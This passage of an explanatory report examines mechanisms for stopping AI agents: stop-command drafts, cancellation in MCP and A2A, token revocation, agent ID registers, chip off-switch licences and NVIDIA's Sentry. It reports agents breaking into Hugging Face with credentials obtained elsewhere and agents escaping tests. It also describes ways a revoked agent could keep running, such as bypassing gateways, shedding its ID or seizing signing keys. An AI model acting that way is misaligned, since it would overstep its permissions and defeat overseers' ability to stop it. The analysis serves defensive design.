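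Larsson sets much stricter conditions than Howlett for resuming. After an attack of this kind, the agent may not restart on its own when a timer runs out or when it concludes that the problem is over. The person or agent responsible for it must authorise the restart, and the log must identify a human who authorised it. For a planned retirement, AITLP allows the agent up to five minutes to finish its current tasks, write a handover for its successor and revoke its own certificate. Five minutes would probably be enough for the ordering agent to match its last order with a payment, which is a large part of reaching a safe state.

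The draft also requires every agent to answer a health check within 30 seconds. After three missed checks in a row, the agent's supervisor treats it as failed and begins either recovery or termination. After a stop, a suspended agent that no longer answers looks like a crashed one, and a supervisor that has not been told about the suspension might restart it. AITLP lists eight agent states, including "stopped" and "failed" but not "suspended".

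Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which addresses a different part of the problem, is an open specification for checking what an agent does at eight points, such as before each call to the model, before and after each use of a tool, and before the final answer is sent. At each point, the surrounding program passes a description of the situation to a set of rules, which return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. If a check itself breaks down, the default is to block the action.

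Microsoft's system is not a stop command. One of its eight points is called "agent shutdown", but it exists for logging and audit at the end of a session. An operator could still use the system to build the receiving end of a stop command. The program would record that a valid stop had arrived, and a single rule would deny every model call and tool call from then on, though a tool that was already running would finish. Because the same rules work with several agent frameworks, a company could write this once for all its agents. The system would enforce the stop locally, but another protocol would have to deliver it, because Microsoft describes no way for one agent to send a verdict to another.

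### Cancellation in today's protocols

Two widely used protocols already have a way to cancel work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies give one another tasks. The exact verbs in technical standards of this kind matter because "must" is binding, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and "may" leaves the choice open.

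Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, covers ordinary requests. The agent sends a notice with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. The server should then stop the work, free the resources and send no result. It may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of work. The notices are "fire and forget", so the sender gets no reply. Over the web, the agent cancels by closing the connection. The server must treat this as a cancellation, but the protocol still only recommends that it stop the work.

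For slow jobs, MCP has an extension that gives each job a task number and lets the agent check on it later. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The job may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The agent is allowed to delete its own record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, so an operator who later asked it which jobs were still running could get an incomplete answer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, the July revision removed the method for listing tasks, so an agent that has lost a task number can no longer ask the server for a list.

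A2A is built around tasks. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes the command for cancelling a task and adds that, "if supported", the sender should expect no more updates about it. The protocol also has a standard error for a task that cannot be cancelled, so the sender can see a refusal. A lack of updates, however, is weak evidence that work has stopped. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as a system for independent agents that may be opaque to one another, so the purchasing agent may never learn that the ordering agent has given part of the job to someone else.

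Other protocols are similar. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to text editors, made its cancellation notice permanent in June, and its *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026) describes the notice as optional. The defence company Anduril has a stricter version. According to its *CancelTask*, a task that has not yet reached an agent ends immediately. Once the task has reached an agent, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible, but it must report either that the task has ended or that it refuses and why.

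| Protocol | May the receiver carry on? | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, ordinary request | Yes, in three listed cases | Nothing |
| MCP, long task | Yes, at its own discretion | That the request arrived |
| A2A | Yes, if it cannot cancel the task | The task's state, or an error |
| Anduril | Yes, if cancellation is impossible | That the task has ended, or why it has not |

There are sensible reasons to let a receiver refuse. A supplier cannot un-send a parcel, and a bank that abandoned a transfer halfway could leave both accounts wrong. The designers of these protocols also wanted to avoid wasting computing power on answers that nobody wants any more. An occasional ignored notice does little harm in that case, but in an emergency the sender needs to know about every notice that is ignored.

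These protocols do have the scope that Howlett's draft lacks. The clinics could use A2A to cancel their job with the ordering agent without owning that agent or affecting its other customers. But the cancellation may go no further. MCP's rules concern one agent and one server, and do not require the server to cancel work it has passed to a third party. A2A's "context ID" might help here. Each task carries one as well as its own number, according to a guide to the protocol from the Agentic AI Foundation. If every agent used the same context ID for all the work that came from one instruction, a future command could name that ID and cover the whole job.

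### How many agents a command would miss

The number of agents that miss a stop command depends heavily on how the command travels. Suppose an orchestrator starts four sub-agents, each of which starts four more, and each of those starts another four, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. Suppose also that the orchestrator has received the command, and that each message to another agent has a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others. The 95% figure is an assumption, but it is enough to compare the methods.

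If each agent passes the command to the four below it, an agent at the bottom hears about the stop only if three messages in a row arrive. The chance of that is 0.95³, or about 86%. The average number of agents still running is

4 × (1 − 0.95) + 16 × (1 − 0.95²) + 64 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 10.9.

If the issuer has a complete list of agents and sends the command directly to each one, only one message has to arrive per agent, and the average falls to 84 × 0.05 = 4.2. Retries make a bigger difference than the route does:

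| Method | Average still running | Chance that all 85 stop |
|---|---|---|
| Relay, one attempt | 10.9 | 1.3% |
| Direct, one attempt | 4.2 | 1.3% |
| Relay, two attempts per message | 0.6 | 81% |
| Direct, two attempts per message | 0.2 | 81% |
| Relay and direct, one attempt each | 0.2 | 81% |

If each message is sent only once, a complete stop is very unlikely whether the command is sent directly or relayed, because all 84 messages have to arrive. Direct messages that fail leave scattered agents running, while a relay can miss a whole branch, because a sub-agent near the top that doesn't receive the command cannot pass it to the 20 agents below it. There is about a 19% chance that at least one of the top four sub-agents misses the command.

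To retry efficiently, the sender needs acknowledgements that show which messages to repeat. MCP's ordinary cancellation notices don't provide this information. Retries also help only when the fault is temporary. If half of the failures are permanent, perhaps because a machine has moved to a new address, even endless retries leave between five and six agents running when the command is relayed from agent to agent, and about two when it is sent to each agent directly.

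The direct method needs a register of every agent, and any agent missing from it keeps running unless something else stops it. If the register omits eight of the 84 agents, a single direct attempt leaves nearly 12 running, slightly more than the relay does. Using both methods with the same incomplete register would leave fewer than one running on average, because the relay reaches most of the agents that the register omits.

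The register also goes out of date while the stop is under way. If an agent starts a helper after the issuer has read the register, nobody will contact that helper. It would help to forbid new agents before reading the register and sending the stop. A relay also works poorly with Howlett's immediate halt, because an agent that has halted cannot forward the command. The software around the agent would have to forward it before ending the agent's process.

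### What companies have now, and who could write a standard

Most organisations seem to be far from any of this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The 459 respondents worked in security and compliance, so they should have known about such a system if one existed. The question concerned one running agent, and stopping a group spread over several companies is much harder.

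Researchers from Cambridge, MIT and elsewhere examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). They recorded any stop or abort controls each agent had, and whether platforms for building agents let customers create their own shutdown mechanisms. They considered these controls especially relevant to agents that run continuously or start in response to an event. Like the Kiteworks question, the entries describe individual products and don't indicate whether a stop in one would reach agents from another company.

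The researchers relied on correspondence with developers and on public information, which is limited. Only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The need for stop controls also varies a good deal between products. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents generally keep the user closely involved, while browser agents give the user little opportunity to intervene. Business agents often become more independent after the design stage. A user watching a chat can press a stop button, but a business agent that processes invoices at 3 a.m. needs a stop control that works when nobody is watching.

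Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the US House of Representatives on 9 September 2026. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish guidance on keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and monitoring them in real time. The guidance would also cover how to "allow, deny, or revoke" an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office.

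The inventory would supply much of the register that a direct stop needs, but each organisation would list only the agents on its own systems. The clinics would list the purchasing agent and the procurement firm would list the ordering agent, with nothing to show that the two were working on the same order. NIST could fix this by including delegation in the standard, which it would have to finish within a year of the bill becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that most organisations could then choose whether to follow the standard, while federal contractors would come under pressure to do so. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

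The IETF is a natural place to standardize the message format, since it already deals with how computers with different owners exchange signed messages. Howlett's and Larsson's drafts show that people want to use the IETF for this, but a working group would have to adopt a draft before it could become an IETF standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could define the levels and the tests for them, much as IEC 60204-1 does for machines. The ISO number Howlett gives for his protocol is only his own suggestion.

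The maintainers of MCP and A2A may be able to act sooner than any of these bodies, because developers already use both protocols in their products and both can carry a cancellation. The maintainers could begin by requiring a receiver to report whether the work has really stopped and to pass the cancellation on to every agent doing part of it.

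## Withdrawing an agent's credentials, services and payments

A stop command works only if the software that receives it carries it out. The services an agent uses can stop it even if that software does not. If the payment company refuses the ordering agent's token, the agent cannot pay for gloves, regardless of what its model writes or who runs it.

Suppose the stock manager asks the marketplace, the payment company, the courier and the email provider to refuse requests from the clinics' agents. The delivery agent on the phone, which a developer's switch would miss, can no longer book a van. The Friday repeat order also fails, because a timed job needs a valid token too. The four agents may keep planning and messaging one another, but they cannot buy anything. Withdrawal does not cancel the order that a supplier has already accepted, or stop an agent that needs no outside service.

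This works only if each service can identify the agents and find out quickly that their permission has been withdrawn, and both are harder than they sound.

### Recognising an agent

Agents often work with a person's own credentials. The Internet-Draft *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) points out that a service then cannot tell whether a person or an agent is calling, or which agent it is. If the purchasing agent logs in to the marketplace as the stock manager, the marketplace has to lock out both or neither.

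Giving the agent its own token solves this at only one service. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion sites. A site can cancel the agent's token and block its internet address, but the agent can move to another site. They therefore propose an ID that each running copy of an AI system would show to every service. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that copy had started. Services would block the ID and report it to the company running the agent, which might shut the agent down after several complaints.

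The links between agents matter most in a coordinated system. In another example, an agent starts sub-agents with several different companies to make scam phone calls. The phone company records every sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Without these IDs, police could probably still trace the calls through internet providers, but more slowly. A user can break the link by copying one agent's instructions into a new agent by hand.

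A cruder option needs no individual IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a service could give agents a separate interface and close it in an emergency. The marketplace could then halt every agent's purchases while dental staff went on ordering by hand. Agents would need a reason to use their own interface, such as permission to make more requests. The paper warned that there might be little time to establish this habit, because agents would soon be able to use websites designed for people. Browser agents can now do so, which means the marketplace would also have to detect agents on the interface meant for people, and the usual "prove you are human" puzzles are unreliable.

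### Checking every call

Cao and Arango Gutierrez put a gateway between the agent and its tools. A call passes through it like this:

1. Before the agent starts work, its operator enters it in a register, which stores the agent's public key and the person or organisation answerable for it.
2. For each call, the agent signs a short message with its ID, the tool's name, the time, a number it never reuses and a digital fingerprint of the details.
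3. The gateway checks that the register still lists the agent as active, that the signature is genuine, and that the message is neither a repeat nor more than five minutes old.
4. It compares the call with the operator's policy, then allows it, denies it, or holds it for a person to approve.

The model has no influence over these checks, so they still work if somebody has tricked it with hidden instructions.

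Holding calls for approval could prevent the half-finished purchases that a sudden revocation causes. The gateway could deny new orders but hold payments for orders that suppliers had already accepted, and the stock manager could approve those payments one at a time. By default, the gateway would refuse a payment if the manager did not respond within five minutes. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), a separate draft with almost the same name, takes a different approach. When an agent loses its authorisation, its unfinished multi-step jobs count as failed, and the register starts any reversing steps that apply, which could include cancelling an unpaid order.

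Cao and Arango Gutierrez acknowledge that an agent could bypass their gateway if its software sent calls by another route, or if a service accepted calls that had not come through the gateway. Howlett's "vault", a separate store for credentials, is a partial remedy. It makes each call on the agent's behalf, so an agent that bypasses the vault has no credential to show the service. That protection fails if the agent gets a credential elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

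### Cancelling a token

Many services accept a signed token without checking whether it has been revoked. A signature proves that a trusted issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it. As API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, explains, the signature does not prove that the issuer still stands by that statement. A service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept the token until it expires, even if the issuer has disabled the account. To enforce a revocation before then, the service has to check information more recent than the token.

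*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a cancellation request to OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on someone's account without their password. The program sends the request to the server that issued the token. An agent may hold an access token, which it shows to services, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token should also cancel the related access tokens, if the server supports cancelling access tokens. But Lodderstedt warned in the final draft that some servers may learn of a cancellation later than others. When the stock manager receives a "success" reply, the issuing server has processed the request, but the payment company may still be accepting the token.

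Cancelling tokens one at a time also requires a list of them, which the stock manager does not have. Singla avoids the need for a list by putting the delegation chain inside every token. If the clinics withdraw the purchasing agent's authorisation, every token that depends on it becomes invalid, including those of sub-agents that the stock manager does not know about. The ordering agent could still buy for the procurement firm's other customers, because those tokens would contain different chains.

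Stopping one job in this way works only if the ordering agent presents the permission chain for that job. An agent that also has valid permission from twenty other practices might be able to buy the clinics' gloves using one of those permissions, and the order would still pass the marketplace's checks.

### Calls that get through after a revocation

Suppose an operator revokes 1,000 agents, each of which makes a call every two seconds. Together they make 500 calls a second. If their tokens last an hour and expire at different times, the average token has 30 minutes left, so the agents make another 500 × 1,800 = 900,000 calls. The same sum works for other methods:

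| How services find out | Average further calls | Most further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hour-long tokens expire | 900,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Services fetch a new list of revoked agents every 15 minutes | 225,000 | 450,000 |
| Five-minute tokens expire | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Gateways refresh their records every 60 seconds | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Services check live, and a revocation takes effect in one second | 500 | 500 |

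Singla allows the 15-minute list for low-risk calls, while Cao and Arango Gutierrez require a refresh at least every 60 seconds. Singla's stricter tier requires a live check on every request, but the result can be out of date because copies of the register have up to 45 seconds to synchronize. Revoking a whole family of sub-agents may take 60 seconds.

Common engineering practices make the token figures worse. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) advises agents to renew a credential once 50–75% of its life has passed, so that work is not interrupted. An agent that renews at the halfway point always has at least half of its token's life left, which raises the average for an hour-long token to 1.35 million calls. The paper also suggests that services tolerate clocks that disagree by about five minutes. This makes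 little difference to an hour-long token, but a service that applied the full allowance to a five-minute token would double the token's life and raise the average in the table from 75,000 calls to 225,000.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. The ordering agent can spend up to €1,200. If every call bought a €10 box of gloves, it would reach that limit after 120 calls, or four minutes, and the loss would stop there even if the payment company was never told of the revocation. For payments, a low spending limit may protect the clinics better than a faster check. An agent that deletes files or sends emails has no such limit unless its gateway imposes one.

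### Telling the other companies

A revocation is of little use until it reaches the companies the agent deals with. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for a service's authorisation server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. A security tool or an outside login provider could send it. The stock manager's security team could send the same request to the servers behind all four services. Because the request covers all of the user's tokens, it would also log out the manager and disable any other agents working under the same account.

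The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards, completed its Shared Signals specifications in September 2025. These let one company send another a signed notice that, for example, it has ended a session or disabled an account. The recipient decides how to respond. The standard notices concern people's accounts and devices, so companies would still have to agree on how to describe an agent or a delegation chain.

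Singla's draft includes an optional revocation notice designed for agents. The register must make its first delivery attempt within five seconds of a revocation and retry if that fails. To receive notices, a service must subscribe, for at most 90 days at a time, to particular agents or to all of them. A service that subscribes only to agents it has already encountered would get no warning about a revoked agent that contacts it for the first time.

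Notices work well alongside short-lived tokens, and they don't require services to consult the register before each call. Suppose that services handling 95% of the calls from the 1,000 agents act on a notice after five seconds, while the rest wait for five-minute tokens to expire. The agents then make about 6,100 further calls on average, down from 75,000, and more than half of those go to the services that missed the notice.

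### When the register does not answer

Live checks let the fewest calls through after withdrawal, but they make every transaction depend on the register. Singla's stricter tier also requires services to fetch a fresh permissions record for every agent in the chain. Each call from a sub-agent three levels below the first agent would require four records and a status check. If all 1,000 agents were at that level, the register would have to answer 2,500 requests a second. A register that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

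During those hours, a service without recent information has to refuse every agent or risk admitting revoked ones. Singla requires refusal in the stricter tier. King and colleagues would refuse agents where the stakes are high, but in lower-risk settings would accept them, log what they do and check them later. Howlett sets a target of half a second for each check but gives no separate rule for an outage. He requires a gateway to validate every badge before accepting a connection, so, taken literally, his rule would refuse every agent. But he lets gateways reuse an earlier answer for a period that the register's operator chooses, which would keep them working through a short outage but also delay revocations.

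Web browsers have faced this choice for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a browser can check with the certificate's issuer whether it has been revoked. Most browsers accepted the certificate if no answer came, to avoid blocking millions of working websites whenever an issuer's server failed. This made the check nearly useless against a capable attacker, because someone who could intercept a victim's connection to use a stolen certificate could usually block the check as well. In 2012, Chrome replaced routine live checks with its own short list of revoked certificates, sent to each browser. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, closed its live checking service in 2025, partly because the checks revealed which websites people were visiting. The industry is also moving towards certificates that last for weeks or days instead of a year or more.

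The comparison with the web is not exact, because a web attacker often sits between the browser and the issuer. A revoked agent is only a customer of the payment company and normally cannot block messages between that company and the register. It could still try to overload the register or break into it, and agents that broke into Hugging Face might be able to. If the payment company accepted agents during the resulting outage, the revoked agent could keep making payments, but refusing all agents would let the attacker shut down everyone else's.

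Short-lived tokens make the choice less stark. If agents renew halfway through a token's life, hour-long tokens let all of them work through a 30-minute outage, and five-minute tokens through one of two and a half minutes. But a revoked agent can also keep working until its token expires. A sensible compromise would be to require live checks for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to use short-lived tokens for tasks such as comparing glove prices.

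### Excluding an agent from the market

Howlett proposes a market in which participating services would refuse any agent whose credentials had been revoked. Each agent would carry a signed badge, and every service would check it against a public register. If an authority revoked the badge, gateways would end the agent's connections and the vault would freeze its unsettled payments without waiting for a stop command. The agent's spending token would be tied to its badge, so a single entry in the register would cut off both access and money. The agent could keep running on the resources it already had, but could not buy computing power, data or anything else from participants.

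He argues that this does not require universal adoption, as long as most gateways, payment processors, computing providers and data sellers enforce it. He compares the agent to a bank that loses its charter and can no longer use the licensed clearing network, however good its own computers are.

Even if most sellers check badges, an agent that can try them all may still find one that doesn't. Suppose ten companies sell the computing power it needs, and each has a 90% chance of checking badges, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the agent will probably find a seller. If it also needs a payment firm and a data seller, with ten of each and the same assumptions, its chance of getting all three is about 28%. With only two payment firms, the chance that both refuse rises to 81%.

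So Howlett is right that not everyone has to join, but the scheme depends on the agent needing something that almost nobody outside it will sell to the agent. Payments are the best candidate, because relatively few networks handle them and governments already regulate those networks. The bank comparison also suggests that regulation matters, because an unlicensed bank faces legal barriers as well as the network's refusal, whereas Howlett's market is voluntary. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to obtain IDs from agents that make large transactions.

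An excluded agent could also drop its badge and pose as a person or ordinary software, since the marketplace serves both and neither has a badge. Howlett proposes that gateways refuse any caller without a badge, but this is practical only for services that deal exclusively with agents. A customer in good standing could also buy on the excluded agent's behalf. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, and see no easy way to prevent it.

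Services would also find it hard to start requiring IDs. The first marketplace to turn away agents without them would lose most of its agent customers, while each of those agents would lose only one marketplace. As Chan and colleagues noted in 2025, IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. The 2024 paper recommended that services start by admitting unidentified agents but limiting how fast they could make requests. This is easier to introduce but much less effective at stopping agents. If 1,000 revoked agents came back without IDs and a service limited each to one call a minute, they could still make 1,000 calls a minute between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to judge whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

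### Privacy and the keeper of the register

Every live check reveals to the register which service an agent is using, and when. For the clinics, a log of these checks would show who supplies them and how often they order. For a personal assistant, it might reveal the user's bank, doctor or political group. Cao and Arango Gutierrez propose a design in which anyone who can query the register can also see who is answerable for an agent. They advise owners to avoid revealing names for agents that do sensitive work.

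A downloadable list of revoked agents is better for privacy because every service fetches the same list, so the register's operator cannot see which agent a service is checking. The list also keeps working through a short outage. Its drawback is the 15-minute delay. A trusted intermediary could hold the legal identity behind an agent, an arrangement Chan and colleagues compare to an internet provider identifying a customer during a criminal investigation. This would protect the clinics from a curious supplier, but not from a government that can compel the intermediary to disclose who they are.

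A mistake by whoever runs the register could also put a company out of business. If services refuse every agent with a revoked badge, one wrong entry may stop a firm's purchases, bookings and payments at once. Singla limits who can make such an entry. Only the party at the start of the delegation chain, or an agent higher up in the chain, may revoke an agent, except in a few listed cases where the register may do so by itself, such as when a parent agent has lost its authorisation or an agent has stopped reporting that it is running. A payment company that notices fraud could refuse the agent itself but could not revoke it everywhere. These rules restrain an honest operator, but a dishonest operator or a successful intruder could misuse the keys that sign the list, which the register also holds.

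King and colleagues distinguish revocation, which they think should be irreversible, from suspension, which an administrator can lift. When the evidence is thin, suspension is the better first step, because a company that has done nothing wrong can resume work without applying for new credentials. In Howlett's proposal, the agent's owner and the authority review the evidence after the badge is revoked. A reinstated agent needs a new badge, so the clinics could run out of gloves before the agent is working again.

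Several registers would spread the power, and Cao and Arango Gutierrez let each gateway choose which ones to trust. But an owner might then register the same agent twice and carry on under one ID after the other was revoked. A dominant company could also refuse to recognise its rivals' IDs and call it a security measure. A seal of approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked, either. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

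A poor design could last a long time once everyone depends on it. The internet's main system for directing traffic between networks lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it offline worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify these claims.

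## Off-switches in chips and data centres

Withdrawing an agent's credentials blocks its access to services but leaves it running, and an agent that has stolen someone else's password may keep its access. The agent still needs a computer to run on, and if it uses a large model, it needs specialised chips, either its operator's or the model developer's.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why AI chips attract regulators. Large clusters of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can withhold the chips, and engineers can measure their work by counting arithmetic operations. In 2023, only three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) made the most advanced processors. A government could plausibly keep a register of such chips, but nobody can count the copies of a downloaded model.

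An off-switch in the chip would also work regardless of what software was running. If a criminal group ran a large open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could cut the group off and no operator would pass on a stop command, but stopping the chips would still halt the model.

### A licence that runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a dead man's switch that stops a chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

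Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would do a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would control that job as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and does no work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, perhaps a regulator or a group of governments.
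3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip no longer works properly.

The authoriser stops a chip by withholding its next licence. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because each one matches a single random number. Taking the chip apart would not reveal the private key, because the chip holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

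The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attacks. An attacker with the right equipment might disable one block, but would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Ansari thinks this estimate is too low once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so the objection affects the chip's cost more than whether the design can work.

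### How long a refused chip keeps working

The length of the licence sets the longest time a chip can run after the authoriser decides to stop it. Because the allowance counts operations and not hours, the authoriser has to estimate how much work the chip does in a day at full speed. A chip that works more slowly lasts longer. Petrie's examples include licences for half a day, a day and a month:

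| Licence length at full speed | Average run after refusal | Longest run at full speed | Longest run at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 6 hours | 12 hours | 2 days |
| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 4 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 120 days |

The averages assume that chips run at full speed and that their licences run out at different times. The whole table assumes that owners renew only when the allowance is used up. A new licence adds to whatever is left, so an owner who renewed a one-day licence at the halfway point would have a day and a half left. To prevent stockpiling, the authoriser would have to limit how many licences it issued to each owner. An owner could not save an allowance by switching the chip off, because the allowance returns to zero when the power comes back.

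These times are far too long for the clinics' problem, because the ordering agent could spend its whole €1,200 within minutes. The licence is better suited to keeping dangerous machines off for weeks after a faster method has stopped them.

Investigators also have to know which chips should be refused a licence. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing its source. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Even a very short licence would not have helped during those four days, because the authoriser would have had no reason to refuse OpenAI.

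Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make them more vulnerable to a failed connection. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that owners have time to restore contact, by satellite if necessary, or to bring in new licences on a storage device. A power cut would be harder to deal with because it would reset every allowance to zero. A data centre that had also lost its connection could not restart its AI chips until new licences arrived.

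Ansari describes a milder version from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A model reply that usually takes two seconds would take more than three minutes. This constrains the chip without shutting it down, and it might give the ordering agent time to match its last order with a payment.

### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who controls the private key can stop every chip that depends on it. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences and make the switch useless. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently, because their owners could not replace the public key in the circuitry. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

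The number of signatures required affects who can order a stop. Suppose five governments hold keys and each is available to sign 99% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, about 5% of renewals fail at the first attempt, and any one government can shut down the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, fewer than one renewal in 10,000 fails, but a thief needs three keys instead of five, and a deliberate stop requires three governments to refuse. This prevents one government from using the switch to harm or coerce others, but a government with good evidence of danger has to persuade two others.

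According to Ansari, nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and the main objection to remote disabling is political. Countries that import chips would be giving a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, the power to turn off part of their infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad.

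An AI system could also target the switch meant to stop it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher ask how to prevent a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from using an off-switch against other AI systems. An agent that obtained the keys could withhold licences from the chips running the systems that monitor it.

NVIDIA opposes off-switches in chips. Preston, in *Nvidia rejects possibility of AI chip backdoor*, quotes its chief security officer's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company offers data centres software that tracks where their chips are, but Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, reports that it has no kill switch either. Petrie's design needs considerable work from the leading chip designers, so a government that wanted it would probably have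 to require it by law.

### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. The ones most relevant to stopping agents are:

| Readiness | Measures | Use against running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Suspending cloud customers, export controls, inspections | Suspension can stop agents; the others mainly affect who has chips and how they use them |
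| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software | Help to find whoever controls the chips |
| Needs research and development | Embedded off-switches, remote disabling, counting operations on the chip | Could stop or slow a chip against its owner's wishes |

"Needs research and development" means that a measure is technically plausible but has no working prototype. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that ordinary computers already use many of the components, though engineers would still have to adapt them and protect them from tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

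Chips already sold would not contain the new circuits. Petrie cites research finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months. Off-switches might then be enough to control the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. But the older chips would still provide as much computing power as before, apart from any that had worn out. A group of agents could carry on using them, because it needs far less computing power than a large training run.

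Ansari also warns that the opportunity to require off-switches may not last. Governments can demand changes to chips while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, but China is investing heavily in its own production. By the time an off-switch is ready, some buyers may have a supplier that leaves it out.

The small model on the stock manager's phone would escape in any case, because it does not need a data-centre chip. Extending licences to phones and laptops would bring a vast number of harmless programs under the authoriser's control. Ansari cites research that finds a similar problem with simply lowering the limits on computing power to catch small models, which would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. (People can also divide a larger model among many ordinary machines.)

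### NVIDIA's Sentry

NVIDIA announced a different kind of hardware control, its Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies had reported agents escaping from tests. The launch post, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), compares the approach to that of web browsers, which became safer once they stopped trusting the code in web pages.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the platform's software runs each agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks the agent can reach. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and can let an agent read from a service but not change anything there. The clinics could use this to let the sourcing agent compare glove prices but not buy gloves. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials out of the agent's reach, much as Howlett's vault would.

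Sentry is a second layer of protection in case an agent breaks out of that software. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the agents run on one processor while Sentry runs on another, BlueField-4, which sits on the machine's only path to the AI model. Sentry inspects the traffic between the agent and the model and can block it. It also examines the memory of the agent's environment, so it does not depend on the agent's account of its actions. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, Sentry quarantines and stops an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its software boundary.

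Sentry is much faster and more precise than Petrie's licence. It can stop one agent and leave its neighbours running, whereas a chip that loses its licence stops working for everyone who shares it. Petrie suggests that future licences might cover only particular models or approved workloads, but thousands of customers' agents may use the same model. However, Sentry protects only operators who choose to install it, and someone who had stolen a rack of chips would have no reason to do so. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* acknowledges, despite its headline, that Sentry is not a universal off-switch.

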